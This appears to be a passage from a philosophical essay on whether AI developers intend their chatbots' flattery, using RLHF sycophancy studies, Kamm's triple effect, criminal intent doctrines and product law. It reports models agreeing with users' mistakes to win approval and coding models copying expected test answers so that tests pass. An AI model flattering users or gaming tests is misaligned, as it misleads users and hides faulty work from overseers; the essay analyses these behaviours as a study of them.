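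More recent work also finds a preference for agreement on some questions but not others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a test of publicly available reward models, which score answers as preference models do. For each question that included a user's mistaken view, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

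Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, grading the agreeableness of answers from three datasets of human choices. In each dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The most common outcome in all three was a tie.

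Much of this preference for agreeable answers was harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. When users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

Approval and flattery can therefore be separated in practice. Whether training a model on people's preferences rewards flattery depends on whom the developer asks and about what. This counts against the idea that nobody could aim at approval without aiming at flattery. It also means that a developer who knows these results can choose which preferences to use.

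### How a slight preference grows

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose a user's message contains a mistake, and the model can give two answers that raters find equally clear and useful. One corrects the mistake and the other agrees with it. A common way to turn scores into predictions is the logistic function, on which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

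1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>).

If agreement adds 0.3 to an answer's score, the agreeable answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.3</sup>), or about 57%. In practice, developers infer the 0.3 difference after seeing that people chose the agreeable answer 57 times out of 100. That is a slightly bigger advantage than Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. In the idealised version that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If β is 1, a round of training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.35. Suppose the model starts by agreeing with the mistake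 20% of the time, and each round begins where the previous one ended:

| Rounds of training | How often the model agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 83% |

The raters still choose the agreeable answer only 57% of the time, but the model now gives it 83% of the time.

The result depends on the raters missing the mistake. If they noticed it often enough for accuracy to add 0.5 to the correct answer's score, that answer would have a net advantage of 0.2, and after ten rounds the model would agree with the mistake only 3% of the time. The evidence from real training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning went on. But when they used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier model, this kind of sycophancy became less common.

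No one in the example seems to have intended the model to agree with mistakes 83% of the time. The raters were trying to pick the better answer, and none of them decided that agreement should be worth 0.3. The program that calculated the scores had no plans for the product. The engineers ran ten rounds because the scores kept rising, and they may not have known why the scores rose.

Suppose that after five rounds a tester tells the engineers that the model agrees with more than half of users' mistakes, and they carry on. If they do so because the answers are also getting clearer, they have accepted the flattery, but if they do so because agreement is raising the ratings and they need higher ratings, they have made it part of their plan. Their actions and knowledge might be the same in both cases.

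A designer can also convey an intention through written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write marking guides for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained some copies of a small model with 20 such guides, and other copies with guides that favoured the opposite qualities. After ten steps of training, the first copies agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the others. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% versus 36.93%).

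The gap is modest, even though the researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to produce one. Someone who asked only for social harmony would not have intended any of this. But a manager who read that line of the guide and approved it could hardly claim to have aimed only at harmony, since the guide's instruction is to leave users' errors uncorrected.

### Three developers

Imagine three companies that release identical chatbots, each expecting the same amount of flattery.

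One company wants to give accurate help and uses approval to estimate how well it is doing. It treats user ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that OpenAI used in training GPT-4o, as a measuring instrument like the tailor's tape, so a high rating for a flattering answer is a measurement error. The company may be careless if it knows that the ratings are unreliable and doesn't look for a better measure. But it does not intend the flattery, which neither serves its goal nor forms part of its plan, so on an intentionalist theory flattery is not a function of its chatbot.

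A company that wants approval *however the model wins it* is harder to judge. It can fairly say that it never chose flattery, because it left the method to the training process, as long as it doesn't know what the method is. Similarly, a landlord who tells an agent to get a tenant out by any lawful means has not yet intended any particular means. But if the agent reports playing loud music at night and the landlord replies, "Good, keep going," the music becomes part of the landlord's plan, even if he would have been just as happy for the agent to pay the tenant to leave.

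The same goes for the company. At first it intends approval but not flattery. If it learns that flattery is earning the approval, and keeps the training *for that reason*, it has adopted flattery as a means. It can do this without preferring flattery to honest charm, since people often intend a means they would gladly exchange for another. But if it keeps the training because a change would be expensive, and would be content to lose the approval that flattery brings, it only accepts the flattery. Whether the company intends the flattery depends on whether it relies on it, so its indifference doesn't settle the question.

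The last company trains its model to flatter because it wants people to come back and knows that flattery brings them back. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for this. People who had received flattering answers rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions, though these ratings were predictions rather than records of actual use.

This company intends to flatter, even if it uses Bennett's argument to say that it only needs users to *feel* that the model is on their side. It gives them that feeling by telling them they are right when they are wrong, so FitzPatrick's reply applies. The company merely foresees the harm to users' relationships, because its plan would work just as well if users apologised the next day to the people they had quarrelled with.

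Flattery is then a reasonable candidate for a function of the last company's chatbot, at least relative to the company's own plan. Users have a different plan. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair," and such comments were about as common for the model that did not flatter. A user who thinks the model is impartial does not plan to use it for flattery. As with the light bulb built to burn out, an intentionalist still has to decide whether the maker's plan alone is enough to give the artifact a function.

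Cheng and colleagues point out that flattery keeps users engaged, which gives all three companies a motive to leave it alone. Only a company that acts on this motive intends the flattery, because it is using the flattery to keep users engaged rather than merely tolerating it.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking fits the argument from means less well, because a hack usually defeats what the developer wants to achieve. When a coding model copies the expected test answers into a program, the program passes its tests, but the developer wanted a program that works. The developer is like the company that wants accurate help and gets highly rated flattery, except that the coding failure is easier to demonstrate.

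A developer who wants a program to pass its tests doesn't thereby intend it to contain the right answers, because containing them is only one way to pass. Similarly, a teacher who wants a pupil to pass an exam doesn't thereby intend the pupil to copy, even if the pupil passes by copying. The fact that a hacked program passes the tests therefore doesn't show that the hack is even closer to the developer's aim than flattery is.

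The two tendencies also differ in how clearly they indicate a mistake in the scoring. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, when a score is supposed to track objective correctness, as software tests do, a reward for bad answers is best understood as a mistake in specifying the test. When the score is supposed to reflect people's preferences, a reward for agreement may accurately record what they preferred. A developer who set out to satisfy those preferences has some reason to call the resulting flattery a success, but it is harder to call a program that doesn't work a success.

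Some developers could still profit from hacking. Suppose a company wants to advertise a high score on a well-known coding test and doesn't care whether its model can program. If it knows that the model gets its score by exploiting the test, and counts on this, it intends the hacking as a means, just as the company that wants return visits intends the flattery. But this company's position would be less secure, because customers who run the model's programs will soon find that they don't work, whereas flattered users may go on thinking they received good advice.

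## Accepting a known effect without aiming at it

A company that does not aim at an effect may fight it, regret it, be indifferent to it or enjoy it. It may even go ahead only because the effect will occur. What the company would do if circumstances changed is a better guide to its attitude than the feelings people tend to describe.

### One tablet, six attitudes

Suppose a drug company develops a hay fever tablet with two active ingredients. One, an antihistamine, stops sneezing but makes people drowsy. The other, a decongestant, clears the nose but tends to keep people awake. The company knows all this before it sells the tablet.

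The company might expect the drowsiness and *work to reduce it*. Its chemists try lower doses and look for an antihistamine that does not reach the brain. The test of this attitude is whether the company gives up something, such as money, time or a little of the sneezing relief, to reduce the drowsiness.

Or the company might *regret the drowsiness but judge it worth accepting*. A better ingredient would double the cost of the tablet, so the company settles for a warning about driving. It would switch if the better ingredient cost no more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is reasonable to assume that people who regret causing harm will be disposed to avoid or minimise it. So a company that claims to regret the drowsiness but passes up a free remedy probably regrets it very little.

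An *indifferent* company does not care whether its product makes customers drowsy. If two formulas cost the same and work equally well but only one causes drowsiness, the company will choose whichever the factory can start making sooner.

A company that *welcomes the drowsiness as a bonus* is pleased that people with hay fever are sleeping better and leaving good reviews. But it would have made and sold the same tablet anyway, and it has done nothing to produce the drowsiness. Duff's teacher, who fails a bad essay and is glad that the mark will hurt, has the same attitude. A company with this attitude can easily start to act for the sake of the drowsiness. It does so if a chemist offers to remove the drowsiness for free and it refuses because it wants to keep the good reviews.

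*Acting because of the drowsiness without aiming at it* is a stranger case. Suppose the decongestant on its own would keep people awake all night, and the company would never sell a tablet that did so. The company put the antihistamine in to stop the sneezing, but it sells the tablet because the antihistamine's drowsiness cancels out the wakefulness. The test is whether the company would abandon the tablet if the drowsiness disappeared and the wakefulness remained, but would not do anything extra to make people drowsy.

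Lastly, the company might *adopt drowsiness as an aim*. It sells the tablet as a night-time remedy and sets the dose high enough to send people to sleep. If a batch left customers alert, the company would look for the fault and correct it.

On an intentionalist theory, only the night-time tablet is clearly for making people drowsy. Companies that fight, regret, ignore or enjoy the drowsiness would all still sell the tablet if it didn't cause drowsiness, so the effect is not part of their reason for selling it. The company that needs the drowsiness to cancel out the wakefulness is harder to classify.

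### Kamm's party

The philosopher Frances Kamm described this kind of reliance in *Intricate Ethics* (2007). Her best-known example is this: a host wants to throw a party for fun, but it will leave a big mess, and the host would not hold it if that meant cleaning up alone. The host foresees that the guests will feel indebted and help clean up. The host throws the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Liao (2008) sets out and criticises this example in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*.

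Kamm builds a principle on this distinction and calls it the doctrine of triple effect, because it adds a third category to the older doctrine's intended and merely foreseen effects. In a contrasting case from Liao, a candidate for a country club's board throws a party so that the members will feel indebted and vote for him. Both hosts expect their guests to feel indebted and would cancel the party otherwise, but only the candidate is trying to make them feel that way.

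If Kamm is right, it is a mistake to hold, as a common test does, that people intend an effect if they would not act unless the act produced it. The party's host would not give the party unless it made the guests uncomfortable, yet seems not to intend their discomfort. Kamm prefers Bratman's marks of intention, which the host appears to lack. The host isn't looking for ways to make the guests feel guilty, and need not hint at the price of the wine if they don't. The host could even sincerely tell them that they owe nothing.

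Kamm explains the difference by ranking the host's reasons. The primary reason for the party is to have fun. The guests' sense of debt is a secondary reason, because it only removes an objection to the party. In another of her examples, someone carries in a tray of dessert on which a friend has left a corkscrew. The person carrying the tray can count on having the corkscrew to open the wine and still refuse to make any effort to fetch one.

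Duff's failure test gives a less certain answer about the party, because the result depends on how much we include in the host's goal. Suppose the guests feel no obligation and go home, leaving the host to clean up. If the host only wanted an enjoyable evening, the party still succeeded. If the host wanted enjoyment that a weekend of scrubbing would not spoil, the party failed, and the guests' sense of obligation was part of how it was supposed to succeed.

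### Objections to triple effect

Liao raises this difficulty for the case Kamm most wanted to explain. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a runaway trolley heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track where one person sits. The side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will kill them anyway unless it hits the one person and stops. Thomson thought it permissible to divert the trolley, although hitting the one person seems to be the means of saving the five.

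Kamm replies that the bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the one, not in order that it will. On her account, the original problem is a trolley approaching the five from the front. Diverting it solves that problem but creates another, a trolley approaching them from behind, and hitting the person on the side track happens to stop it.

Liao finds this implausible, because nobody in that situation aims to protect the five only from the front. A trolley from behind would kill them too. The bystander wants to stop the trolley from hitting them, and it will stop only by hitting the one. The party is different because having fun and getting the house clean are separate enough that one can be the goal and the other an obstacle.

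He also argues that Kamm's version of Bratman's marks is too demanding. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass some nuts at a party. You happen to notice that they contain something he is fatally allergic to, and you pass them. You did not search for a way to kill him, and if he changes his mind about the nuts, you will not try anything else. Liao thinks you clearly intend to kill him all the same.

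Whether Liao is right may depend on why you pass the tray. If you do it only to be polite, you could welcome the man's death without intending it, monstrous as that would be. If you do it to get rid of him, you intend his death even though you did nothing to create the opportunity. Either way, Liao's example shows that a lack of effort is weak evidence of innocence. A developer who never looked for a way to make a model flatter people, and wouldn't bother to restore the flattery if it vanished, might still have released the model to exploit that flattery.

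Liao also doubts that the distinction matters morally. Suppose you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant, and you would not do so unless you expected him to insist on paying. You want a pleasant evening and not his money, but Liao thinks you are taking advantage of him, even if you resolve not to hint at the size of the bill and to refuse his first offer to pay. This is a good objection to using triple effect as an excuse. It is a weaker objection to the distinction itself, because your friend can have good reason to feel used even if the dinner was not *for* getting money out of him.

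### A weak model with a charming manner

Imagine an AI company has trained a new model that costs half as much to run as its current one but makes more mistakes. The managers would not release it for the savings alone, because they expect annoyed users to leave. Then trials show that the model is charming. It praises people's questions and agrees with much of what they say, and users forgive the mistakes. Nobody trained it to be charming. The managers release it only because the charm will offset its mistakes.

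On Kamm's analysis, saving money is the managers' primary reason, losing users corresponds to the mess, and the charm corresponds to the guests' sense of debt. To test this, suppose a late update makes the model much less charming. If the managers cancel the release, they may have been relying on the charm without aiming at it. If they tell the engineers to restore the charm, they have made it an aim.

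But Liao's objection to the trolley case applies here too. The managers probably don't want lower running costs regardless of what happens to subscriptions, since both affect profits. If their goal is a larger profit, the charm is a means to it because it keeps subscribers. The case looks more like Thomson's loop than Kamm's party, so the managers could not easily use triple effect to deny that they intended the charm.

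Even if Kamm's analysis did fit, a secondary reason can still give something a function. A car has a silencer only because its engine is loud, and people don't buy cars for their silencers. But a silencer is still for quietening the engine, because engineers fitted it to do that. The charm differs because the managers found it in a model they had already trained, where nobody had put it, and then made a decision that depended on it. That difference disappears once they ask for the same charm in the next version.

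Relying on an effect is therefore closer to giving it a function than regretting it, ignoring it or being pleased about it. The charm helps explain why the model is on sale, whereas a fan's hum does not help explain why laptops contain fans. Bentham would have called the charm directly rather than obliquely intentional, because the prospect of it helped persuade the company to release the model. On Houkes and Vermaas's use-plan theory, the charm could also be a function relative to the company's own plan. These arguments do not apply to a company that would have released the model just as readily without the charm.

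### Purpose, knowledge and virtual certainty

Criminal courts also have to distinguish aiming at an effect from accepting it when a defendant says he never wanted anyone to die. Many US legislatures have drawn on the American Law Institute's 1962 Model Penal Code. Under its general rule, reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, people are guilty of an offence only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the law requires for that offence. They cause a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object." To cause it knowingly, they need only be aware that it is practically certain.

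The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2*, which proposes similar definitions for Washington, gives an example of killing knowingly but not purposely. A children's rights advocate blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She is practically certain that the explosion will kill the night guard, though she would prefer not to injure him. In the terms used for the hay fever tablet, she regrets the death but judges that destroying the factory is worth it.

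The Model Penal Code treats both purposeful and knowing killings as murder, so two killers can be equally guilty without having had the same state of mind.

English judges had more difficulty because they had fewer terms to work with. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, while a reckless killing is manslaughter. In *R v Woollin*, decided by the House of Lords in 1998, the defendant had thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The trial judge told the jury that they could find an intention to injure if Woollin must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder.

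Woollin appealed, and the House of Lords, then the highest court for England and Wales, replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that talk of a substantial risk had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and that jurors should look for something much closer to certainty. Lawyers have argued ever since about how he described the effect of the correct direction: "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result."

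One reading is that foresight is *evidence* of intention. If a man knew that his act was virtually certain to kill, jurors may conclude that he meant to kill, but learning his actual aim could change their minds. On the other reading, foreseeing a virtual certainty counts as intending it, so learning his aim would make no difference. *Woollin*, a commentary on the judgment, traces the disagreement to an earlier case, *Moloney*. The commentator had read *Moloney* as treating foresight only as evidence, but notes that Lord Bridge, who gave the main speech, classified a result as intentional if the defendant foresaw it as a "moral certainty."

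Lord Bridge's example was a man who boards a plane for Manchester to escape his pursuers, although Manchester is the last place he wants to be. By Duff's failure test, he does not intend to reach Manchester in particular, because his escape would still succeed if fog diverted the plane to Leeds. He does intend to board that flight, which may be why it seems natural to say that he intends to fly to Manchester.

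Lord Steyn's statement goes too far as a general account of intention. Dentists are virtually certain that some injections will hurt, but nobody would infer that they are trying to cause pain. The statement is much easier to defend as a rule about when a killer deserves a murder conviction.

### Approving of an unwanted death

German courts go further and count some killings as intentional even though the killer thought death was only possible. Hefendehl (2024) distinguishes three grades of *Vorsatz*, usually translated as "intent," in *Der subjektive Unrechtstatbestand (Teil 1)*, a set of lecture notes for law students in Freiburg.

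A man sets fire to his barn to collect the insurance money. German lawyers would say he has *Absicht*, or purpose, with respect to both the money and the burning of the barn, which is a necessary step towards it. He knows that his friend is inside and will die. He does not want that, so he has no *Absicht* to kill, but since he is certain of the death he has "direct" *Vorsatz*, or intent. If he had thought only that someone *might* be inside, he could still have the weakest grade of intent, *dolus eventualis*.

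The leading case on *dolus eventualis* dates from 1955. Two men planned to rob another and considered choking him unconscious with a leather belt. They realised that this might kill him, so they decided to knock him out with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, the victim fought back, and they used the belt after all, and he died. According to *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory*, the robbers had thought it possible that strangling the man would kill him and regarded his death as extremely unwelcome.

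The Federal Court of Justice held that the defendants had killed with *dolus eventualis*, because they accepted that the man might die and did not stop. The court reasoned that they had "approved", in the legal sense, of a death they did not want.

As Hefendehl explains, people can "approve" of a result in this sense without wanting it or thinking it good. It is enough that they reconcile themselves to it for the sake of their goal, are prepared to put up with it, or are indifferent to it. A person who trusts, seriously and on factual grounds, that the result will not happen is only negligent. The Bundesgerichtshof was still applying this test six decades later, in *BGH 5 StR 498/15* (2016), and described it as settled law.

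This is almost exactly the "knowing acceptance" in the argument about AI developers, and German law classes it as a form of *Vorsatz* (intent). It is probably the closest precedent for the second premise, that designers intend what they knowingly accept.

A puzzle from 1911, which Hefendehl includes among the standard cases, shows a difficulty with the idea of acceptance. A man at a fair bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a stallholder's raised hand without hurting her, but he hits her hand. He knew this could happen, but it also lost him the bet, so it is odd to say that he accepted the injury for the sake of winning. He accepted the *risk* of injuring her. Developers who want working programs are in a similar position if they release a coding model that sometimes cheats. They may accept the risk of cheating for the sake of the programs that work, but each time the model cheats,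 they don't get the working program they wanted.

### Finding an intention or assigning blame

The courts do discover facts about people's minds. The robbers recognised the danger and carried on, and either of those claims could have been false. But calling this attitude a kind of intent looks more like a decision about how seriously to treat it.

The history of the rule supports this. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* traces it to the nineteenth century, when the jurist Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach persuaded his contemporaries that punishment should deter people from wanting to break the law. His theory centred on direct intention and excluded an older doctrine of indirect intention. This left out some serious wrongdoing, and later theorists created *dolus eventualis* to cover it. German law also lacks a separate category of recklessness. English and American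 judges have one, so they can define intention more narrowly.

French lawyers use a similar-sounding term, *dol éventuel*, for deliberately endangering someone, and they refuse to equate it with intention. Two drivers, one in Strasbourg and the other just across the Rhine in Kehl, could each kill someone after accepting that they might, with exactly the same thoughts. A German court could say that the driver in Kehl killed with a form of intent, whereas French law would place the Strasbourg driver's fault between intention and negligence. Since the drivers' thoughts were the same, it would be strange if they were trying to do different things.

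German courts interpret *Absicht* (intention) according to the purpose of each statute, much as regulators define a product's "intended use" to suit the rules they enforce. Hefendehl's rule of thumb is that the offender must aim at the result if the statute concerns an advantage for the offender, such as enrichment in fraud. Knowing about the result is enough if the statute concerns a disadvantage for somebody else, as with suppressing a document.

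Judges can also disagree about what counts as acceptance when the possible harm is very grave. In a later case, a man who knew he had HIV had unprotected sex with a partner who did not know. The Federal Court of Justice found that he had accepted the risk of injuring her but not the risk of killing her, reasoning that people must overcome a higher inner threshold before accepting a death. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the leather-belt case, in which recognising the danger and carrying on had been enough.

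This is not an objection to the German rule. Someone who strangles a man while reconciled to his death may deserve the same conviction as someone who wants him dead, and the difference doesn't matter to the victim. But a theory of function must distinguish between a thing doing its job and a thing going wrong. The robbers chose the belt to make a man unconscious long enough to rob him, and they had tried to avoid killing him by using a sandbag. A court can convict them of an intentional killing without supposing that the belt was for killing.

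## Keeping a product on the market despite a known effect

A company that sells a product with an unwanted effect may have years to stop, whereas the robbers with the belt had only moments. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but milder flattery can last as long as a model stays in service, and the developer could retrain or withdraw the model at any point in that time. By the second year, nobody at the company can still say they hoped the problem would be rare. Tolerating an effect for this long looks more deliberate than a single decision to release a product, so it might be a stronger reason to count the effect as part of the product's function.

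Some intentionalist theories allow people to confer a function by keeping a thing. Neander's definition, which Bamford quotes, extends to things that an agent merely "put in place or retained." Suppose a storm drops a log across a stream, and a farmer who crosses on it tells the council's workmen to leave it there. The log is now for crossing the stream, although nobody designed, made or moved it. But the definition concerns the purpose for which someone retained a thing, and people also keep things for no purpose, as when old wiring stays in the walls of a house because nobody has taken it out.

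### Plants left uncut

In one of Artiga's examples, the owner doesn't have to give an instruction. Plants grow naturally in his garden, and his neighbour is allergic to them. Artiga writes that if he knows this, "not cutting them intentionally" gives the plants the function of annoying his neighbour.

The example fits the theory better if the gardener has to leave the plants *in order to* annoy the neighbour. The theory's intentional condition requires someone to design, produce or intend to use the thing for the effect in question, and a person who leaves plants alone for some other reason isn't using them to annoy anybody. The example can also be read as requiring only that the gardener knows about the allergy and decides not to cut the plants, whatever his reason. On that reading, any gardener who knowingly put up with a neighbour's sneezing would give the plants the function of causing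 it, and a developer who knowingly put up with flattery would give a chatbot the function of flattering.

The example is meant to show that function also requires control. Artiga imagines sitting in his living room and deciding that the Eiffel Tower is a bird nest. This gives the tower no new function, because he has no power over it. He understands control broadly, to include creating an object, changing it or just moving it, and he suggests that purposely refraining from changing it might be enough. The gardener could cut the plants, so leaving them can count as control. Someone across the road who also dislikes the neighbour may be delighted by the sneezing, but her delight gives the plants no function because they aren't hers to cut.

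Control matters for AI models because developers release them in different ways. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can alter it or switch it off. But if a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Whatever the company later thinks of the flattery in those copies, only the people running them can decide whether to keep them.

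For a similar case, Artiga refers readers to McLaughlin (2009), in *Intentions and the Functions of Artifacts*, a chapter that opens by discussing "actual and virtual (re)assembly." Juvshik explains in *Artifactualization without Physical Modification* that virtual assembly happens when people turn an existing object into an artifact without altering it. His examples include driftwood that someone carries home to hold wine bottles and a rock that a household uses as a doorstop.

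But Juvshik denies that a mere intention is enough. A person who thinks a branch would make a good walking stick has not yet made it one. They have to do something, such as walk with it, or take it home and tell people it is their new stick. This raises a doubt about the garden, where the owner apparently does nothing. A footnote in the same paper suggests an answer with the example of a person who votes in a faculty meeting by intentionally not raising a hand. This counts as voting because the chair has just asked for a show of hands. Likewise, leaving the plants is more like an act if the owner mows every Saturday and steers around them.

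Even then, it may seem strange to say that plants are *for* annoying someone. If a wet summer kept the pollen down, the spiteful gardener would be disappointed, but a botanist would find nothing wrong with the plants. Artiga's theory can account for some of this unease. He thinks that an effect is clearly a function only when people intend it and have also reproduced things of that type because of it. If they only intend it, the function is marginal. When people adopt a natural object, its function may explain where it is or why they maintain it, but not why it exists or has its form.

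The same limit applies to a developer who discovers flattery in a finished model and keeps the model because of it. That decision helps explain why the model is still in service, but not why its training turned out as it did.

### What the gardener would do without the pollen

Suppose the gardener leaves the plants uncut all summer, knowing about the allergy. His reason may be any of these:

| Why he leaves the plants | What he would do if they stopped producing pollen |
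|---|---|
| He wants to annoy his neighbour | Lose his reason for keeping them |
| He is too lazy to cut them | Go on leaving them |
| He likes the flowers | Keep them for the flowers |
| A contractor wants £2,000 to dig out the roots | Go on leaving them |

The plants, the sneezing and what the gardener knows are the same in every case, but he keeps the plants *for* the annoyance only in the first. The man who likes flowers keeps them *despite* the annoyance, and for him their function is decoration. As with the old wiring, the lazy man and the man who can't face the bill don't keep the plants for anything.

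One test is whether the person would still keep the product if the effect vanished and nothing else changed. If they would, the effect is not the reason they are keeping it, or at least not the whole reason. This test applies Duff's question about failure to a decision to leave something alone.

We need to imagine the effect vanishing by itself, because otherwise the gardener's reluctance to pay could be mistaken for a wish to keep the plants. He would refuse to pay £2,000 to get rid of them, but once we imagine the pollen disappearing for free, it becomes clear that he never cared about it.

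Mixed motives are harder for the test to detect. Suppose the gardener loves the flowers and also enjoys the sneezing, and either would be enough to make him keep the plants. He would still keep them if the pollen vanished, so the test suggests that he isn't keeping them to annoy anyone, although he may be. We can learn more by asking whether he would let the neighbour replace the plants, at her own expense, with a pollen-free variety that has identical flowers. If he wanted only the flowers, he would have no reason to refuse, so a refusal would mean that he has another reason. That reason could be spite, but it could also be that his mother planted them.

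These answers stay the same however long the inaction lasts. If a gardener has been too lazy to cut the plants for ten years, his neighbour has more reason to be angry with him, but he still isn't using the plants against her. His long inaction does give her better evidence for suspecting that he is.

Prisons show that an institution can last a long time with a known failing that is not part of its purpose. Jeremy Bentham hoped that penitentiaries would be "a mill for grinding rogues honest." They were not, but they flourished in the nineteenth century anyway, and Bamford quotes the historian Nikolaus Wachsmann asking why their constant failure has made no difference to their survival. People might keep prisons to punish offenders or to get them off the streets, and put up with the failure to reform them. If prisons began to reform everyone they held, few governments would close them for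 that reason, so the failure is probably not why societies keep them.

### The hornet and the leaking hose

Some philosophers have tried to define functions without referring to what anyone wants. According to Bamford, Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect of its being where it is that explains why it is there. Spikes on a gate, for example, are there because they keep out intruders, so that is their function. Applied to retention, this definition would make a product's function whichever of its effects explains why it stays on the market.

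In one of Christopher Boorse's 1976 counterexamples, a hornet in a farmer's woodshed buzzes so alarmingly that he is afraid to go in and kill it. The hornet is still there because it frightens the farmer, but nobody would say that frightening him is what the hornet is for. Artiga uses the example to argue that functions can't simply be "reasons for existence," since many things explain why an object exists or persists without giving it a function.

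In Boorse's other case, a scientist has built a laser connected by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can repair it he breathes the escaping gas and falls unconscious. The break releases gas, and it remains unrepaired because it releases gas, so on Wright's account releasing gas would be its function.

The two cases are also a problem for the vanishing test. The farmer would kill the hornet if its buzzing no longer frightened him, and the scientist would wake up and mend the hose if the gas stopped escaping. Neither the hornet nor the damage to the hose would remain without its effect, and the same is true of plants kept out of spite.

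The scientist is easy to set aside because he is unconscious and so has no control over what is kept. The farmer could buy a can of spray, so a lack of control doesn't fully explain his case. But he stays out of the shed to avoid a sting, and the buzzing isn't how he avoids one. He would be happiest with no hornet at all. The spiteful gardener, by contrast, needs the pollen to get what he wants. So the vanishing test works only for someone who can remove a thing and chooses to keep it, and a failure to survive the test matters only if the effect serves one of that person's ends.

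Reward hacking can persist in much the same way as the leak. Suppose a team keeps whichever coding model passes the most tests. One model passes by copying the expected answers into its programs, and the engineers keep it because they haven't noticed. If it stopped cheating, its score would fall and they would replace it. The cheating therefore explains why they keep the model, but it does so by hiding from them that the model is faulty. The engineers don't keep the model for its cheating, just as the scientist doesn't keep the break in the hose for the chlorine it releases.

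Flattery might keep a model in service more openly. A company might, for example, plan to retire a flattering chatbot but give in when customers who have grown fond of it protest. The managers then keep the chatbot to placate these customers, and if they were protesting the loss of its flattery, it placates them by flattering them. Like the farmer, the managers may want to be rid of the effect, but the flattery is a means to their end, as the buzzing never was for the farmer. Even if they resent the flattery, they would have to count its sudden loss as a failure, since the protests would start again.

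If customers had instead asked for the old chatbot because it was quick or because they had saved years of conversations in it, the managers could have removed the flattery without losing what they had kept the chatbot for.

Defenders of selection theories also limit when retention can give a trait a function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait can acquire a function without helping its bearer to reproduce, because "differential retention is enough." This means the trait must help its bearer to last better than others in a population. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, describes a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. A single hose in a laboratory does not belong to a population in this sense, though several versions of a chatbot competing for one place in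 a company's app might. But such a function would not come from the developers' intentions, so it could not be used to defend the argument's first premise.

### "Intended use" in product law

Regulators often need to know what a product is for, and sellers often know that customers use it for something else. In the United States, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition it is not approved to treat. For instance, some musicians take beta blockers, which are heart drugs, for stage fright. If treating stage fright became an intended use, the manufacturer would face additional legal duties about approval and labelling.

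The US Food and Drug Administration revised its definition of intended use in 2021. Under the revised rule, a firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use does not by itself mean that the firm intends that use. The older rule required manufacturers who knew of such a use to provide labelling for it.

The word "solely" still allows officials to consider a firm's knowledge alongside other evidence, such as what the firm says about a drug and how it has designed and distributed it. A manufacturer that merely reads in a journal that violinists take its heart drug for nerves has done nothing to make the drug a remedy for nerves. If it sends sales staff to recommend the drug to a conservatoire's doctor for auditions, the drug has a new intended use. The vanishing test gives the same results. If every violinist stopped taking the drug, the manufacturer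 in the first case would keep selling it as a heart drug, but in the second case it would have no reason to send anyone to the conservatoire.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as set out in instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from this purpose but may result from human behaviour that the provider could reasonably foresee. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both. A company can thus have duties regarding something it foresees without that becoming part of what its system is for.

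Flattery does not fit neatly into either category, however. Both laws concern what people do with a product, but a chatbot may flatter someone who is using it as instructed. In that respect, flattery is more like a drug's side effect than an unapproved use, and no special rule is needed to establish that causing cold hands is not what a heart drug is for.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew sold guns to traffickers. It also complained that the makers sold pistols that appealed to the cartels and had not made serial numbers harder to remove. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that these allegations were not enough to show that the makers had aided the sales, because a company aids a crime only if it takes part and wants the crime to happen. Failing to police dealers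 or improve a design might show indifference, but not an attempt to make illegal sales succeed.

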